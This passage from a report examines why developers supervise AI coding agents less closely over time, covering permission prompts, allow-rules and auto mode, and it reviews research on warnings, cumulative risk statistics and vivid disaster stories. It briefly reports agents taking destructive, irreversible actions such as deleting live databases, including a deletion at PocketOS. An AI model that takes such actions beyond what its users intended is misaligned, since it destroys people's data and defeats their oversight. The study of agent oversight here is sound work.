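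The people who reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users, averaging about five sessions a day over at most five months. They also tended to reach that point late in the period, after Anthropic had released new models. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have wanted from the start.

The same study sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions tended to label them as involving a person when none was involved. If coding agents took irreversible actions at the 0.8% rate Anthropic found in this sample, a session of 40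 actions would include at least one about 27% of the time. Developers would therefore often see irreversible actions turn out well.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data on interruptions from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed stable over time, even as the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. However, developers corrected the agent or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

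The stable rate is consistent with Anthropic's finding because Baumann and colleagues tracked a changing group of developers by date, while Anthropic compared users by experience.

### Approved prompts, rejected plans and allow-rules

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If it counted the same way both times, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%.

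Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, so they clearly don't approve everything by reflex. They reject only 3% of permission prompts, but few commands deserve to be refused, whereas a plan can be wrong in many ordinary ways, such as being based on a misunderstanding of the task or using a clumsy method. Nobody can tell whether 3% is too low without knowing how many prompts users should have rejected.

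The approval rate also leaves out commands that Claude Code runs without asking because they match a pattern in an allow-rule. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or call a cloud provider. A developer who adds such a rule to stop prompts about test runs may not realize how much else it allows.

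Allow-rules should remove mostly routine prompts and leave users a riskier set to judge, so the rejection rate should rise. It apparently fell, which could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

At some point, 62% of users had turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks off. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look weak. They still show that a large minority of users had already turned off most of their permission prompts.

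### What developers say about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 31.8% said they step back once an agent has performed reliably, and 20.6% said they approve requests by default.

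One interviewee was quite worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that," the interviewee said, "I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing that the code worked and shipping it without reading any of it.

Other answers suggest more care. Almost half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. It is hard to know how far to trust these answers, given that 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have grown less careful is higher than the third who admitted it. People who click through prompts without thinking may not notice that they do it.

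Experienced developers looked more disciplined in an earlier study, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 of them work for about 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. These developers planned the work, supervised the agent and checked what it produced. The sample leaned towards people who liked AI, and the 13 knew researchers were recording their screens. They also mainly controlled the quality of the software, and a developer can insist on good code while paying little attention to the commands the agent runs to produce it.

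The survey by Wu and colleagues supports that distinction. In it, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and careful code reviewers were almost as likely to do so as the rest. Developers were least likely to approve requests to read secrets without close review (21% often did) and most likely to do so for access to the internet and outside tools (36%).

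Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. The rest reflects how particular developers treat particular kinds of work, measurement error and factors the survey did not cover. So a developer's general habits seem to affect how much autonomy they give an agent far more than the kind of work does.

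Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated by using more safeguards.

### Why knowing about incidents goes with less careful approval

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none. The odds of approving this way were about three times as high in the first group. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds ratio was 2.76. The plausible range is wide, from 1.32 to 5.78, because the second group was so small.

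The survey asked about incidents and supervision at a single point in time, so it cannot show which came first or whether hearing about incidents makes developers careless. Someone who approves commands freely has more chances to see an agent do something alarming, and the question about incidents counted problems as ordinary as a password left in generated code. Heavy users may also hear about more incidents and have more prompts to answer. The analysis adjusts for months and frequency of use, but not for the number of prompts per day or work pressure. Some people may tick more boxes in surveys, although leaving out the 12 respondents who gave the same answer for every action type did not change the result.

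The correlation could exist even if awareness makes developers safer. Suppose 80% of the first group would have approved actions without close review if they had never heard of an incident. Awareness would then have lowered their rate by ten points to the 70% found in the survey, which is still higher than the other group's 43%.

### Code review over seven months

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and Anthropic compared users at different stages. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead followed the same 400 people over time. They used 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

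The approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Among reviewers, 52% approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Over the same months, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

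Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They argue that people whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. This is the weakest step in their argument, because if agents wrote better code, an equally attentive reviewer would find fewer faults and so approve more and comment less. Someone with good reason to trust the code might also sensibly spend less time on it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and cannot rule out that the agents improved.

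They did find that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence that better agents aren't the only explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate, especially when the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

### Six explanations for the change

Several things could lead developers to supervise agents less closely, and each predicts something that the others need not:

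| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Underweighting | Developers relax after uneventful sessions even when they know the true risk |
| Fatigue | Care returns after a break, or when prompts are fewer |
| Better models | Supervision depends on the model in use more than on the developer's experience |
| Justified trust | Developers relax where a mistake would be cheap and stay careful where it would be ruinous |
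| Watching instead of approving | Developers who auto-approve still stop harmful actions in time |
| Who keeps using agents | Individuals do not change, but relaxed users stay longer |

The rise in auto-approval could occur without anyone changing their habits if cautious users are more likely to quit. Suppose 80% of new users are cautious and auto-approve 10% of their sessions, while the other 20% are relaxed and auto-approve 60%. The average is 20%. If relaxed users are six times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they make up 60% of the people who get there, and the average at that point is 40%. A sixfold difference is large, so this is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but it could easily explain part of it, since people who find prompts tedious may give up on agents or use them less. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same reviewers, but nobody appears to have published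 a similar study of auto-approval. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users, so they could not compare them with people who had quit.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic doubts that better models are the only cause of agents' growing autonomy, because the longest turns (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, instead of jumping with each new model. That evidence is suggestive at best, since people may need weeks to find out what a new model can do. A longer turn may also mean only that the user set a harder task.

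Developers may stop reading prompts because they are tired, or turn them off because they are irritated, without misjudging the risk. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto switched to auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. But ordinary tiredness wears off overnight, so if fatigue explains a rise in auto-approval over hundreds of sessions, it would have to be accumulated annoyance. No study has checked whether developers go back to reviewing actions when they get fewer prompts.

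The usage data give some support to the explanation that experienced users watch agents instead of approving each action. Interruptions rise partly because users who auto-approve can't refuse an action at a prompt, so they have to interrupt to stop it. But for this alone to raise the overall rate from 5% to 9% of turns as the share of auto-approved sessions rose from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the rest, which would be strange. Experienced users therefore probably interrupt more than beginners in the same mode, although they may also be setting harder tasks that need more correction.

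Many developers say they prefer to work this way. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers who used agents, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones.

Yet most interruptions have little to do with catastrophic actions. The most common reason Anthropic identified was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching the agent also can't stop some actions in time. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and someone reading the agent's output as it appeared would have seen the command only once it was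 running. A developer who watches instead of approving each action can still reject a bad design ten minutes later, but needs to stop a deletion before it starts.

**Justified trust.** Developers who relax their supervision for good reasons should do so mainly where mistakes do little harm, and many say they do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 56.1% would never grant an agent full administrator access. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven action types. They may have had other protections or been tired of getting more prompts, but careful adjustment to the stakes would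 produce the opposite result.

Even 750 clean sessions are weak evidence about catastrophes, as the earlier calculations showed. They are much better evidence about ordinary mistakes, which happen often enough to show up in a developer's own sessions. A developer may have good reason to trust an agent to avoid those mistakes, and then trust it with deletions too.

Underweighting fits a gradual relaxation of supervision after good results, including among the 31.8% of respondents who step back once an agent has performed reliably. It also fits a gap between what developers say and do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but more concerned developers were no more likely to use safeguards. Laboratory participants similarly overestimated the chance of a rare loss and still took the gamble. However, being concerned about a risk is different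 from estimating its probability, and a worried developer may approve a command anyway to meet a deadline.

Nobody has yet separated underweighting from justified trust. Under both explanations, developers would supervise less after sessions without problems. Whether they relax too much depends on the rate of catastrophic actions, which no one has published. A researcher would need to know the risk, ask developers to estimate it, and check whether their supervision matched their estimates. Studies of auto-approval also haven't separated fatigue from a deliberate switch to watching the agent instead of approving each action. They haven't followed individual users long enough to show how much of the rise in auto-approval comes from those who keep using the agent.

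Anthropic's original comparison is now hard to repeat because most new Claude Code users since August 2026 have started in auto mode. A user who never approves an action by hand may just have kept the default. Researchers could instead study which users switch to manual approval, and whether they do so after something goes wrong.

### What developers want before granting more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into overlapping categories:

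| What developers asked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% |
| A clear view of what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Limits on what the agent can do | 34% |
| Ways to undo or contain mistakes | 19% |

Reliability is the quality developers can judge best from their own sessions, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. An agent that completes 99% of its tasks correctly could still delete a database once in several thousand sessions. The ability to undo a mistake matters most in that case, yet fewer than one in five answers mentioned it. One respondent who did mention it would accept broad autonomy if the agent could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

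Respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey most often chose a lasting record of the agent's activity (57.9%) from a list of possible improvements, followed by finer control over permissions and resources (56.1%). Developers can keep such a record themselves, but only 20% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a developer's approvals and refusals when to check in. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make it less likely to ask about that file again, while refusals make it ask more. In a small test with simulated developers, it checked in on 6 of 11 file changes for a cautious developer and 4 of 11 for a permissive one.

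Hedwig could spare developers many pointless prompts, but it would learn from the same uneventful sessions as they do. If a developer approved five changes out of fatigue, Hedwig would count those approvals as trust. Shukla and colleagues partly guard against this by letting developers set fixed rules, such as never writing to the folder that holds production settings, which Hedwig enforces regardless of past approvals.

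## Warnings and incident statistics

Developers learn little about rare catastrophes from their own sessions, so a company that sells a coding agent could warn them that the agent sometimes deletes live data, or publish how often this happens. In laboratory experiments, people who read the odds of a rare loss usually give it more weight than people who have only sampled outcomes. But many developers would read such a warning after hundreds of good sessions, which may affect how they respond.

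### Warnings before and after safe experience

*The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested whether the timing of a warning matters. Participants chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, but each press had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Half the participants read a warning about this risk before their first choice, and the other half read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the beginning.

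By the second half of the first experiment, everyone had read the warning. In that half, people warned midway took the risk about 19 percentage points more often than people warned at the start, but chance could explain the difference. People warned at the start had also pressed the risky button less in the first half, so they had seen fewer of its 13-cent payoffs.

The second experiment removed that difference by showing people, after every choice, what both buttons would have paid. In the second half, people warned at the start took the risk in 53% of choices, compared with 80% for people warned midway.

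Barron and colleagues had excluded the few participants who saw the $15 loss, which could have skewed the comparison. In a third experiment, they deducted losses only at the end, so nobody saw one while choosing and everyone stayed in the analysis. The gap was about the same, at 46% against 71%.

Bayes' theorem implies that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief. The updated belief is proportional to the starting belief multiplied by the probability of each piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication does not change the product. A warning followed by 50 safe outcomes should therefore lead to the same belief as 50 safe outcomes followed by the warning.

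### Primacy and inertia

Barron and colleagues attribute the gap to two effects, primacy and inertia. People give a warning more weight when it is the first thing they learn, and they tend to repeat what they have been doing. People warned midway had pressed the risky button in most of the first 50 rounds, and some kept pressing it after the warning.

Inertia was strong in all three experiments. According to the fitted model, a typical participant who had just pressed the risky button five times in a row had about an 87% chance of pressing it again. After five safe presses in a row, the chance of switching to the risky button was about 20%.

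To separate the two effects, Barron and colleagues compared people with the same recent choices. Those warned at the start were still about 7 percentage points less likely to take the risk in any one round than those warned midway. That small difference grew because each safe choice made another more likely. Habits from the first half mattered most right after the midway warning and had largely faded 25 rounds later. Over the whole second half, primacy accounted for 70% to 90% of the gap, if its amplification by inertia is included. These figures may overstate primacy, since the model included only the last five choices, so the effect of any longer-lasting habit would be attributed to primacy.

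A fourth experiment tested whether an early warning works only if people are making decisions. For the first 50 rounds, 60 participants just watched what the two buttons would have paid. People warned before this phase later took the risk in 77% of their choices, and the difference between them and people warned after it could be due to chance. An early warning seems to work best when people start making decisions right after reading it.

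For a coding agent, this suggests showing the warning when a developer first makes a risky choice, instead of putting it in a manual. Installation may be the wrong moment, because most new Claude Code users now start in auto mode without choosing it. The warning might work better when they first turn off checks or give the agent the password to a production database. Even a developer with 500 good sessions has no experience with that choice the first time they make it. Nobody appears to have tested whether a warning at that point works like one given at the start.

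Data on medicines fit the same pattern. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered that cisapride, a stomach drug, carry a prominent warning about patients who should not take it. Barron and colleagues cite a study in which use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Car owners were also less likely to respond to a recall if they had owned the car for more than two years.

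However, these groups differ in more than experience. A patient who has taken a drug for a year without trouble has some evidence that it is safe for them. The same caution applies to the survey finding that developers who know of incidents approve actions less carefully.

### Whether the risk was worth taking

The risky button paid more on average, about 11.5 cents a press (0.999 × 13 cents − 0.001 × $15) compared with 10 cents for the safe button. Someone who cared only about average earnings should have pressed it every time, and people warned midway came closer to doing so.

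Over 100 presses, the safe button pays $10. The risky one pays $13 if no loss occurs, but it has a 9.5% chance of at least one loss, which leaves the player down about $2 or worse. A cautious person could reasonably prefer the certain $10. Barron and colleagues gave 50 other people a full description of both buttons and asked them to commit to 100 plays in advance. Of those who had to pick one button for all 100 plays, 28% picked the risky one. Those who could split their plays between the buttons put 24% of them on the risky one.

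Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning moves people towards what they would choose with full information. They may be right, but even people warned at the start took the risk about twice as often as people who read a full description. Seeing 13 cents repeatedly seems to persuade people more than reading about it.

In the earlier worked example, where a catastrophe happens once in 10,000 lightly supervised sessions and wastes 500 hours, light supervision loses time on average, so a warning that made developers more careful would help them. The same warning could waste the time of a developer whose agent works on a disposable copy.

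### When a description conflicts with experience

A warning about a rare catastrophe seems to contradict a clean record, although both can be accurate. In *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016) studied the general problem of how people combine a description with experience that conflicts with it.

Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018) found in *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* that accurate descriptions hardly changed how well people did in simple tasks, because people could easily learn the same thing by trying the options. A warning about catastrophes could still be useful, since a developer can't easily learn the rate of a 1-in-10,000 event from experience.

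Later experiments confirm that the timing of descriptions matters. In *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey (2021) introduced descriptions at different points in a task and found that people used them differently depending on how much experience they already had. The three experiments in *Better early than never*, with 1,037 participants, found that people used both description and experience when they had both, but that descriptions had more influence when they came before experience than after it. When people read the description first, seeing the rare event while sampling did not affect their choices.

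This last result fits poorly with the fourth experiment by Barron and colleagues, in which an early warning had no clear advantage when people only watched outcomes at first. Sixty people may have been too few to detect a modest effect. If so, an early warning could help even a developer who spends the first weeks watching a colleague use the agent.

### News of other people's disasters

Publishing incidents as they happen tells developers about failures they would never see in their own sessions. Newell, Rakow, Yechiam and Sambur (2016) found that such news could backfire. They used the game described earlier, where players choose a house in a safe village or one of two risky villages that pay more. One group learned only about disasters that hit their own house, another about disasters anywhere in their village, and a third about disasters in either risky village. All three groups could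 read the odds.

The third group, which had the most information, took the most risk. In an article republished by his university, UNSW, Newell suggests that having full information reinforced the impression that most of the time, nothing bad happens. The game's odds make this plausible. If disasters strike the two villages independently, a player who hears about both will hear of no disaster in about 89% of rounds.

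A larger, preregistered study in 2019 did not reproduce the finding. A team that included three of the four original researchers repeated the comparison between village news and news from everywhere with 242 people, compared with 60 in each of the original experiments. Liang and colleagues report that news from every village did not produce the predicted increase in risk-taking. In two other experiments, with 240 people in total, the researchers marked damaged houses in red for 50 rounds. They expected this record of past disasters to make players more careful, but found no evidence that it did.

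Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Newell cites an analysis of house sales after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which suggested that buyers lowered their estimates of earthquake risk as information about earthquakes spread. But US communities that saw a flood on local television bought more flood insurance, even though they had not been flooded themselves.

News of disasters should matter more to developers than to players in the village game. The players already knew the odds, so they learned nothing new about their risk from another disaster. A developer who doesn't know how often agents delete databases learns something from hearing that one did, though not how often it happens.

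Regular reports of good outcomes may be more dangerous than reports of disasters. Liang and colleagues mention an experiment by Yechiam, Rakow and Newell in which summaries of past outcomes made people underweight rare events even more. A dashboard that reports "no incidents" after each session would give developers this kind of summary, adding to the reassurance they already get from their own work.

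### Adding up a small risk

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per session is easy to dismiss. Over many sessions, the same risk becomes much harder to ignore. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* sessions is 1 minus the chance of a clean record, or 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the worked example, this gives:

| Sessions | Equivalent to | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One session | 0.01% |
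| 1,000 | One developer for a year | 9.5% |
| 2,500 | A team of ten for three months | 22% |
| 5,000 | One developer for five years | 39% |
| 10,000 | A team of ten for a year | 63% |

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein applied this idea to seat belts in 1978. A single car trip is almost never fatal, but people make tens of thousands of trips in a lifetime. People who read the lifetime risk were more likely to say they would wear a seat belt than people who read the risk of one trip. Saying so is weak evidence that they would wear one on every trip for years, especially when nearly all the trips end safely.

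Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether the effect survives repeated choices with feedback. In each round, participants chose between a small certain loss and a 1% chance of a much larger one. In the first experiment, they could pay 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Most of the other experiments framed the choice as a decision about flood insurance. Some participants read that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and others that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. Participants then made 15 choices and learned after each one whether the loss had occurred. To keep the stakes high, the researchers paid about 1 in 100 participants according to their choices.

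| Experiment | People | Chose protection, told 1% | Chose protection, told 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 70% |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 77% |
| Flood insurance, with earnings carried over | 1,051 | 56% | 68% |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 1,019 | 72% | 78% |

These figures are estimates for the first round. The difference between the groups stayed about the same over all 15 rounds, except that among residents of flood-prone counties it vanished in the round just after a flood. This was apparently because some insured people dropped their insurance, and the group told 26% had more insured people to begin with.

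Even with the cumulative figure, people relaxed in the abstract gamble. The share choosing protection fell by about one percentage point a round in both groups while no loss occurred. By round 15, about 56% of the group told of a 26% risk chose protection, slightly below where the group told of a 1% risk had started. In the next two experiments, protection hardly declined in either group. Fifteen rounds is also a short test compared with 1,000 sessions a year. Paying for insurance takes one click, while careful supervision takes effort throughout a session.

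### Choosing the period

Stating a risk over a longer period gives a larger probability but also makes the danger seem further away. In their fifth experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues told participants the chance of a flood over 1, 5, 10, 30 or 200 years. The four longer periods raised insurance purchases by 14 to 17 points compared with the one-year figure, with no reliable difference among them, even though the stated chance rose from 5% over five years to 87% over 200.

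The sixth experiment varied the probability and the period separately. Each additional 10 percentage points of probability raised purchases by about 4 points over 10 years but only about 2 over 200 years, so people took the period into account. Very small total probabilities were still easy to ignore. Fewer than 40% bought insurance against a 1% chance over 10 years, compared with more than 55% for a 10% chance.

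By that standard, the risk in the worked example is noticeable over one year, when it adds up to 9.5%. If catastrophes happened once in 100,000 sessions, the yearly risk would be only 1%, and a developer might dismiss it.

A longer forecast would also be less reliable for an agent than for a river, because models and permissions change every few months. Adding up the risk across a team partly avoids this problem. A manager could tell ten developers that together they have a 22% chance of a catastrophe in the next three months. Chaudhry and colleagues tested only longer periods, so it is unclear whether people would respond the same way to a risk shared across a team.

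When a warning states the risk over a fixed period, people may act as if the danger has passed once the period ends. Some participants who had seen the risk stated over five or ten years dropped their insurance right after round 5 or 10. A regularly updated figure for "the next 1,000 sessions" might avoid this.

Cumulative risk figures can also make a sensible risk look reckless if they leave out the cumulative benefits. Suppose catastrophes happen once in 30,000 sessions. Over 5,000 sessions, a developer has a 15% chance of at least one, but light supervision would save 167 hours and lose an expected 83, so it would still be worthwhile. If catastrophes happened once in 10,000 sessions, light supervision would save the same 167 hours but lose an expected 250. A fair statement would give both the time saved and the chance of disaster.

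Giving both the single-period and cumulative probabilities may help people who would misread either one. Residents of flood-prone counties who saw no flood in the game chose insurance 65% of the time when they read only the one-year risk, 70% when they read only the 30-year risk and 68% when they read both.

### What a useful incident statistic needs

All these presentations need a figure for *p*, and nobody has published one for catastrophic actions by coding agents. A count of incidents is not enough. The cisapride warning followed 61 reported incidents, including four deaths, among about 5 million users of the drug, or roughly one report for every 82,000 users. Without the number of users, a reader could not tell whether 61 reports meant a common danger or a very rare one.

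Even the rate of 1 in 82,000 is the wrong figure for many patients, because the warning concerned people who should not have been taking the drug, and their risk was presumably much higher than average. Permissions can create the same problem for coding agents. Suppose the average rate is 1 catastrophe in 10,000 sessions, and 95% of sessions run in a sandbox where the rate is only 1 in 100,000. The rate in the other 5% is about 1 in 550. The average would badly mislead a developer who gives an agent access to live data.

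The statistic also has to separate harm by severity. Most of the problems that Tang and colleagues found caused only extra work or lost trust, so a single total for "incidents" would mostly count minor problems and could change even if the number of deleted databases stayed the same.

An incident statistic should also name the model version, since an update can change how often an agent oversteps. It should state the time span it covers as well. In the UNSW article, Newell warns that people may take a "one-in-100-year" flood to mean that the next 99 years are safe. A developer could misread "1 in 10,000 sessions" the same way. Newell recommends stating how many events occurred between two dates, such as four floods in one half-century and ten in the next.

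For coding agents, that advice works only if the incident statistics include the number of sessions. If incidents rose from four to ten in a year while sessions grew tenfold, the number of incidents per session would have fallen by three-quarters.

An invented example with these details might read, "From January to June, 40 of 200,000 sessions in which version 3 could change live data without approval ended in permanent data loss." That is 1 in 5,000 sessions. A developer who runs 100 such sessions a year can work out that, at that rate, the chance of at least one loss in three years is about 6%.

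Splitting incidents into more groups makes the estimated rate for each group less certain. If a company divides 100 recorded catastrophes by four permission levels and five model versions, each of the 20 groups contains five on average. With five catastrophes, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about a third of the observed rate to more than twice as high. Companies could pool similar versions or permission levels to get steadier estimates, as long as they state what they have combined.

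### What current incident reporting supplies

The public collections described earlier count incidents but not sessions. They are useful for learning how failures happen, but their counts can rise because agents have become more dangerous, because more people use agents, or because people report a larger share of failures.

Companies that run agents know how many sessions there are but can't see all the harm, and developers may never report the rest. Anthropic's August 2026 figures on harm in flagged sessions would give a rate of detected harm if the company also published the share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

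A better figure would combine the two kinds of record. Developers would report serious losses, and the company would match each report to a session, the agent's permissions and the model version. An outside body would need to check both the reports and the session counts, because some developers would not report embarrassing mistakes and a company that sells agents has reason to prefer a low number.

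Counting near misses would let a company make the estimates faster. If luck prevents nine in ten attempted deletions from causing harm, attempts are ten times as common as catastrophes, so the company needs only a tenth as many sessions to record the same number of events. It would still have to estimate how often an attempt causes harm, and to count attempts stopped by a reliable safeguard separately from those stopped by luck.

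## Vivid accounts of disasters

Grigorev's account of losing his course platform teaches developers how one database deletion happened to someone who knew the tool well, but not how often agents delete databases. Most developers have had no such catastrophe themselves, so a story like this might make them more careful by giving them an example to remember and making a rare outcome easy to imagine. People judge risks partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?*, a study of vaccination stories, examines this heuristic as one explanation for why stories persuade.

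People who know a gamble only from a description also tend to overweight its rare outcomes, but the description includes the odds, which most accounts of disasters leave out.

### Does vivid writing persuade people?

In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory studies of whether vivid information persuades people more than dull information, and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". In two later experiments, Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) found a possible reason why so many people believe in the effect. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did.

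Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, reported more positive results. They combined 43 experiments involving 7,575 people, mostly students, and measured the advantage of vivid messages with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The advantage was 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions. A *d* of 0.31 means the average person who received the vivid message was more persuaded than about 62% of those who received the dull one.

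These figures are probably too high. Without the outliers, they fall to 0.17 and 0.22. Blondé and Girandola also had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which would tend to inflate the effect. Vividness changed attitudes less when the topic was negative, such as a deleted database. The meta-analysis did not cover behavior.

Vivid details can make a message less persuasive. They did so in a 1993 experiment by Frey and Eagly with 171 students (*d* = −0.46), perhaps because they distracted people from the argument. A reader of a disaster account could similarly remember a founder's panic and forget which access token caused it.

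### Personal stories and vaccine statistics

Cornelia Betsch and colleagues compared stories with statistics in several experiments on vaccination, which is useful but occasionally does harm. Participants read how often a vaccine caused adverse events, along with forum posts by people who had or had not suffered one.

In the first experiment of *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015), 277 German students considered a vaccine against an invented disease. The stated rate of adverse events was 5% or 40%, and 1 or 8 of the 20 posts described such an event. The students estimated the probability of an adverse event and rated how risky the vaccine seemed, in varying order. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how strongly the stated rate and the posts affected each judgment.

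| Judgment | Effect of the statistic | Effect of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, as a percentage | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Felt risk | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Felt risk, rated after estimating the probability | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The statistic largely determined the students' probability estimates, while the stories had more effect on how risky the vaccine felt. Felt risk was also the best predictor of whether they intended to get vaccinated, which is the strongest reason to think that stories could help developers. Someone who underweights a rare failure may already have a sensible estimate of its probability, in which case a better statistic wouldn't fix the problem. A story might change how the risk feels, which seems more closely tied to the choice. However, the experiment measured only intentions, and even its lower rate of 5% is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example.

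A second experiment, with 464 people recruited online, kept the statistic at 20% and varied the posts. Participants' sense of risk depended on the share of posts that described harm, while the number of posts (10 or 20) made no detectable difference. Developers could therefore overestimate the danger if they read only about disasters, or underestimate it if they read a forum full of success stories.

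A story's emotion seems to affect felt risk more than its level of detail. Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues (2011) varied both in *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks*. Emotional stories raised felt risk more than unemotional ones, but more detailed stories had no more effect than less detailed ones. The number of stories that described harm (2 or 4 out of 10) also had more influence than the stated risk (20% or 40%).

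Adding an incident rate to a story probably wouldn't weaken its effect. In a study of 458 people, *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers* (Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase, 2013) found that summary statistics had the least influence on perceived risk, stories had more, and the two together had the most.

Broader comparisons of stories and statistics give mixed results. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories on intentions. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive when a threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally. Statistics were more persuasive for mild threats, non-health topics and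 harm to other people. A stranger's lost database is a severe loss, but it doesn't concern health or affect the reader, so these results don't clearly favour stories or statistics in that case.

Ma and Nan (2025) reviewed 30 earlier reviews in *The persuasive effects of narratives* and also found mixed evidence when comparing stories with statistics. Outside health, however, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* that stories increased people's sense of environmental risk and their intention to act.

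### Fear appeals and remedies

A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into protecting themselves. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons from 84 manuscripts, covering 19,736 people. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals had an overall effect of *d* = 0.31 on intentions and behaviour.

The effect was larger when the message explained that the recommended action works (0.35) than when it didn't (0.18). Researchers call this explanation response efficacy information. For example, a tetanus warning might say that vaccination is the most effective protection. Telling people they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without).

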